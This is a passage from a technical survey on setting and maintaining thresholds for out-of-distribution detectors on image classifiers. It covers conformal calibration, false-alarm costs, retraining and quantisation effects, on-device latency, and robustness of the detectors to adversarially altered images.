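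The operator sets the threshold from held-out ID inputs alone and only has to choose what share of them to flag. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the usual rule, which comes from a family of statistical methods called conformal prediction. These methods assume only that new ID inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. To flag 5% of ID inputs, the operator sorts the n held-out scores from lowest to highest, uses the one at position l as the threshold, where l is 0.05 × (n + 1) rounded down, and flags any input that scores lower.

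This rule flags at most 5% of new ID inputs on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the average guarantees nothing about the one set that the operator actually has. For scores without ties, the share of new ID inputs that a given threshold accepts follows a known distribution, Beta(n + 1 − l, l), as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses the same distribution to plan how much data an outlier detector needs. For a 5% target, it gives these ranges:

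| Held-out ID inputs | Position l | Share of new ID inputs flagged, in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With only 100 calibration inputs, the detector may raise twice as many false alarms as the operator intended. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 for most purposes. Keeping the false alarm rate within one percentage point of a 5% target in 95% of cases takes about 1,800 inputs, and keeping it within half a point takes about 7,300.

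These numbers apply to independent inputs, and a thousand frames from one video contain far less information than a thousand separate photographs. Bramantyo, Faridi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification*, discarded 4,907 of 11,163 images as near-duplicates, many from rapid bursts. Training images are also unsuitable for setting the threshold. A network tends to be more confident about them than about new images, so the threshold would be too high and flag too many inputs.

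An overall rate of 5% can also hide large differences between groups. If one poorly lit camera supplies 5% of the images, a detector could flag every image from that camera and no others, and still meet its target. Separate thresholds for each camera solve this, but each threshold needs its own held-out images.

Setting the threshold at a round number gives no control over the false-alarm rate. Bramantyo and colleagues use an MSP of 0.5 as a reference threshold for five classifiers, and describe it as a simple baseline rather than the best value. They trained two of the classifiers with label smoothing and one with mixup. Both methods lower confidence, so the same threshold may flag quite different shares of familiar images from one classifier to another.

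### Nearly all alarms are false

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. In the 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was about 33% for energy and 51% for MSP, and at those rates the results would be:

| Detector | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
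|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49 | 4,995 | 1.0% |
| Energy | 67 | 4,995 | 1.3% |
| One that catches every OOD input | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

Energy detects 18 more OOD inputs, but about 99% of the alarms are false with either score. The ideal detector in the last row is hardly better, because the threshold alone determines the number of false alarms. Some false alarms are still useful, especially with MSP, which tends to be low for familiar inputs that the classifier labels wrongly.

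Handling the alarms can take far longer than computing the score. If a person spends ten seconds on each of the energy score's 5,062 alarms, the work takes 14 hours. By comparison, the extra 0.03 ms per image that energy seemed to need on one network adds three seconds in total, and a nearest-neighbour search, at an extra 1.4 ms per image, would add less than two and a half minutes. A slower detector can therefore save time overall if it catches as many OOD inputs with fewer false alarms. If it flagged only 1% of ID inputs, it would raise 999 false alarms, which would take under three hours to handle.

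How much an alarm disrupts use also depends on how the system responds to it. The meat classifier of Bramantyo and colleagues can return "No Result" and leave the judgement to the user, who can easily take another photograph. With video, a system can wait for evidence from several frames before it reacts. One detector tested in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) combines the last 20 frames, which cover one second.

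Nimi, Arefeen and colleagues (2021), in *EARLIN*, show that a detector can even make the whole system less accurate. They count an ID input as a success if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, and an OOD input as a success if the detector flags it. With ρ for the share of inputs that are OOD,

overall accuracy = classifier accuracy × share of ID inputs accepted × (1 − ρ) + share of OOD inputs caught × ρ.

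The 2020 CIFAR-10 classifier was right about 94.8% of the time. With 100 OOD inputs in 100,000, overall accuracy is 94.7% without a detector and 90.1% with the energy detector. The detector raises overall accuracy only if more than about 6.6% of inputs are OOD. The formula assumes that the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often, so it overstates the loss of accuracy for a score such as MSP, which flags wrong answers more often. It also counts every failure equally, though an operator may gladly accept many false alarms to avoid one dangerous mistake.

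### When the model changes

An energy threshold is valid for only one set of weights, because retraining can shift every logit without changing any probability. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) notes that this shift has no limit. For the cat-dog-horse network, a threshold of 3 accepts the cat photograph (4.170) and flags the airplane (2.464). If retraining lowered every logit by 2, the same threshold would flag the cat, and if retraining raised every logit by 2, it would accept the airplane.

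A shift of this kind doesn't change MSP, but the MSP threshold must also be reset after retraining, because training changes how confident a network is. Switching to label smoothing, mixup or LogitNorm can lower the MSP of most familiar inputs, and the old threshold would then flag too many of them.

Recalibrating with a fitted temperature changes both scores. A temperature of 2 would halve the cat's logits and give it the same scores as the airplane, so an MSP threshold of 0.7 and an energy threshold of 3 would both flag the cat. An operator can keep the old thresholds by computing the scores from the original logits and using the recalibrated probabilities only for display.

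Standardising energy against ID images, as Zhang, Huang and Cao do, still requires fresh ID data after retraining. If retraining doubled every energy score and added 2, the standardised scores would stay the same only if the operator scored ID images again and recalculated the average and spread. Those new scores would be enough to set a new threshold directly. The average class logits that Gursoy and Mansard subtract before computing energy are also specific to one trained network.

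### Lower precision

Quantisation saves memory by storing a network's numbers in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers with only 256 possible values, but it changes the logits slightly. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) points out that small changes in the logits cause only small changes in energy or MSP, and that a decision flips only if the score crosses the threshold. If no logit changes by more than 0.1, each exponential changes by a factor between exp(−0.1) and exp(0.1), so the energy score changes by at most 0.1. An MSP of 0.70 would stay between 0.656 and 0.740.

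The final outputs may also be integers. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) explains that integers are enough for choosing a class, but a detector must first convert them back to the values they represent. If an 8-bit format stores probabilities in steps of 1/256, many confident predictions get the same MSP.

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements, covering 16 quantisation methods, ten image-text models and six detection scores, including MSP and energy. The effect of quantisation on detection depended heavily on the model and the number of bits. For a large CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 trained on the web collection LAION, no method reduced the average AUROC by more than 2% of its original value with 8-bit weights or 5% with 4-bit weights.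 For a smaller CLIP model trained on the same data, some methods reduced it by about 10% with 8-bit weights and by 20% to 25% with 4-bit weights. Detection sometimes improved, most clearly on a convolutional model. These figures pool all six scores, so they do not show whether quantisation degrades energy or MSP more.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can stay the same when the old threshold fails. In the worst conversions, Bouguerra and colleagues saw confidence fall for both ID and OOD images, so a threshold from the original model would flag too many familiar images. They also found that simple conversion after training generally left the models' logit scale, which multiplies the similarities before softmax and so acts like a temperature, out of date. Refitting this scale reduced the average calibration error of fully quantised models to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for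 the original models. Refitting also changes the scores, so the operator should set the threshold afterwards.

Accuracy on familiar images is not enough to show that a conversion is harmless. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights barely changed accuracy on familiar images but lowered one transformer's accuracy by 4.02 percentage points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The study measured classification rather than detection, but it shows that the loss can be larger on inputs that an ordinary validation set leaves out.

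The threshold should also be set on the device that will run the model, because a real chip can behave differently from a simulation. Bouguerra and colleagues only simulated quantisation on ordinary hardware. In tests of an anomaly detector, *EdgeZSAD* (2026) measured a relative error of 0.92% in the first block of the network when a processor simulated quantisation, and 3.55% on the target chip. The chip was converting some values from 16 to 8 bits internally. Adjusting their range reduced the error to 1.26%.

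Storing a model's weights in fewer bits doesn't always make it faster. When Bouguerra and colleagues ran a CLIP model on an RTX 3090 graphics card with widely used 8-bit software, memory fell from 358 to 180 MB, but the time per batch rose from 19.6 to 81.1 ms because the software had to convert the weights back for every calculation.

### What the operator can see

Many operators use a classifier through an online service and see only what it returns. They can compute MSP from the top probability alone, but the energy score requires the raw logits, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

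If the service returns the log-probability of every class, an operator can average them and flip the sign to get a score that ranks inputs approximately as energy does. This requires the mean logit to be nearly constant across inputs. Weight decay tends to make it so, but the operator can't check this without seeing some logits.

The top few probabilities are not enough to calculate the average log-probability across all classes. Suppose a service with 1,000 classes returns five probabilities that add up to 98%. The other 995 classes share the remaining 2%, and their average log-probability is −10.8 if they share it equally but can be far lower if they don't. Rounding causes a similar problem even when the service returns every probability. With four decimals, 0.00004 and 0.000001 both appear as 0.0000, although their logarithms are −10.1 and −13.8.

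The top few raw logits would be much more useful. If the five largest are 12, 8, 7, 6 and 5, their exponentials add up to about 167,400. None of the other 995 logits can exceed 5, so their exponentials add at most 147,700. The energy score computed from only these five logits is therefore too low by at most 0.63, and MaxLogit is exact. Leaving out the rest may not make detection worse, since Shijo and colleagues found that logits at some ranks are unsuitable for detecting OOD inputs.

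A service may also replace its model without notice. Sending the same set of familiar images at regular intervals would reveal the replacement, because their scores would change.

### Running on small devices

MSP and energy suit phones and other small devices because they add almost no computation to the classifier. In *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) estimate that a Mahalanobis detector that also runs the network backwards needs four times the computation of plain classification.

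On a phone, the choice of classifier matters far more for speed. Bramantyo and colleagues timed five classifiers of meat freshness on a Samsung Galaxy A55 and compared the scores on images without meat, such as empty trays and cutting boards:

| Classifier | Time on the phone | Accuracy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 6.36 ms | 97.63% | 24.0% | 13.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.21 ms | 98.10% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
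| ResNet-50 | 76.92 ms | 97.63% | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Swin-T | 108.17 ms | 97.51% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 462.75 ms | 94.42% | 1.67% | 0.83% |

The slowest of the five classifiers took 73 times as long as the fastest and was the least accurate, although energy and softmax confidence both worked very well on it. These times cover only the 32-bit classifiers, not the network that the full system runs first to cut the meat out of the picture. Energy had the lower FPR95 on four of the five classifiers, but the test was easy because an empty tray looks nothing like meat.

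Response time is critical in a vehicle. Yuhas and colleagues calculate that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during a one-second detection and 2.8 metres during a 100 ms detection. It would travel about 13 metres in the 463 ms that the slowest phone classifier takes.

Researchers tested two detectors on small robot cars with a Jetson Nano, or a Raspberry Pi with a Coral accelerator chip. Both detectors were autoencoders, separate networks that run alongside the main model, so they took much more computation than MSP or energy. Smaller input images and lower numerical precision cut response time by 37.5% and AUROC by 3.5% for one detector, and cut response time by 51.2% and AUROC by 0.7% for the other.

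The hardware also restricted the design. The Coral chip could not run one function in the original networks, so Yuhas and colleagues had to replace it and retrain the networks. On the Jetson's graphics processor, 16-bit precision was slower than 32-bit in most configurations. The researchers also had to regenerate the calibration data for the 8-bit version of one detector.

### Rejecting inputs before sending them

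Some devices send their images to a server because the classifier is too large to run locally. A small detector on the device can then reject unfamiliar images before the upload. In the EARLIN system of Nimi and colleagues, the device runs only the first few layers of the classifier, which take up at most 256 kB. It measures how far the resulting features lie from their average on ID images. The average times were:

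| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detection on the device | 32.8 ms |
| Communication with the server | 186.5 ms |
| Classification on the server | 47.8 ms |

The device responds to a rejected image after 32.8 ms because only the first step runs. An accepted image goes through all three steps and takes 267.1 ms, compared with 234.3 ms if the device sent every image without checking. Early rejection reduces the average time only if unfamiliar images are common. In one test, the detector accepted 95% of ID images and caught 92.6% of OOD images. At those rates, the average falls below 234.3 ms only when more than about 10% of images are OOD. If half are OOD, the average is about 153 ms. If only one in a thousand is OOD, the average is 255 ms, and nearly all the images the device rejects are familiar ones that needed an answer.

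The "device" in this experiment was a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory, so a phone might take longer. The detection rates may also be too high. The OOD images came from older collections, and a detector that uses early layers could respond to the resizing artefacts in some of them.

MSP and energy cannot reject an image this early because they are computed from the classifier's final outputs. A device could instead run a complete small classifier and use its scores as a filter. MobileNetV3-Small took only 6.36 ms on a phone. However, the server's larger model might correctly classify an image that is unfamiliar to the small classifier.

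### Deliberately altered inputs

Neither score offers real protection against someone who alters images to deceive the detector. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%, which leaves the content of an image recognisable. The attacker knew the detector and aimed to make OOD images look familiar, ID images look unfamiliar, or both. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROCs were:

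| Detector | No changes | ID images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training, MSP | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| Adversarial training with outliers, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attacker altered both the ID and OOD images, almost every OOD image scored higher than almost every ID image on the ordinary transformer. The study did not test energy, but energy is computed from the same logits as MSP, so an attacker who can control those logits should be able to manipulate either score.

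Adversarial training recovered part of the loss, but MSP still did worse than chance when the attacker altered both groups. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.5% to 77.0% or 84.3%. Training may not account for the whole drop, because the adversarially trained networks had a different architecture from the transformer.

ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method, recovered much more and stayed close to the transformer on unaltered images. It trains a separate network to distinguish ID features from OOD ones, instead of using MSP or energy. The training data are altered ID images, altered photographs of food as outliers, and artificial features from a generator. An operator therefore has to train and run an additional network and find suitable outliers. On CIFAR-100, ATD's AUROC fell from 87.7% to 55.3%, hardly better than chance, when the attacker altered both groups.

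Testing a detector only with attacks on the classifier makes it look safer than it is. One earlier defence had a detection AUROC of 81.3% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its classifier, but 54.4% when they attacked its detector. Attackers without access to the system may weaken detection less. ATD kept an AUROC of at least 86.5% when both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were altered to fool other models.
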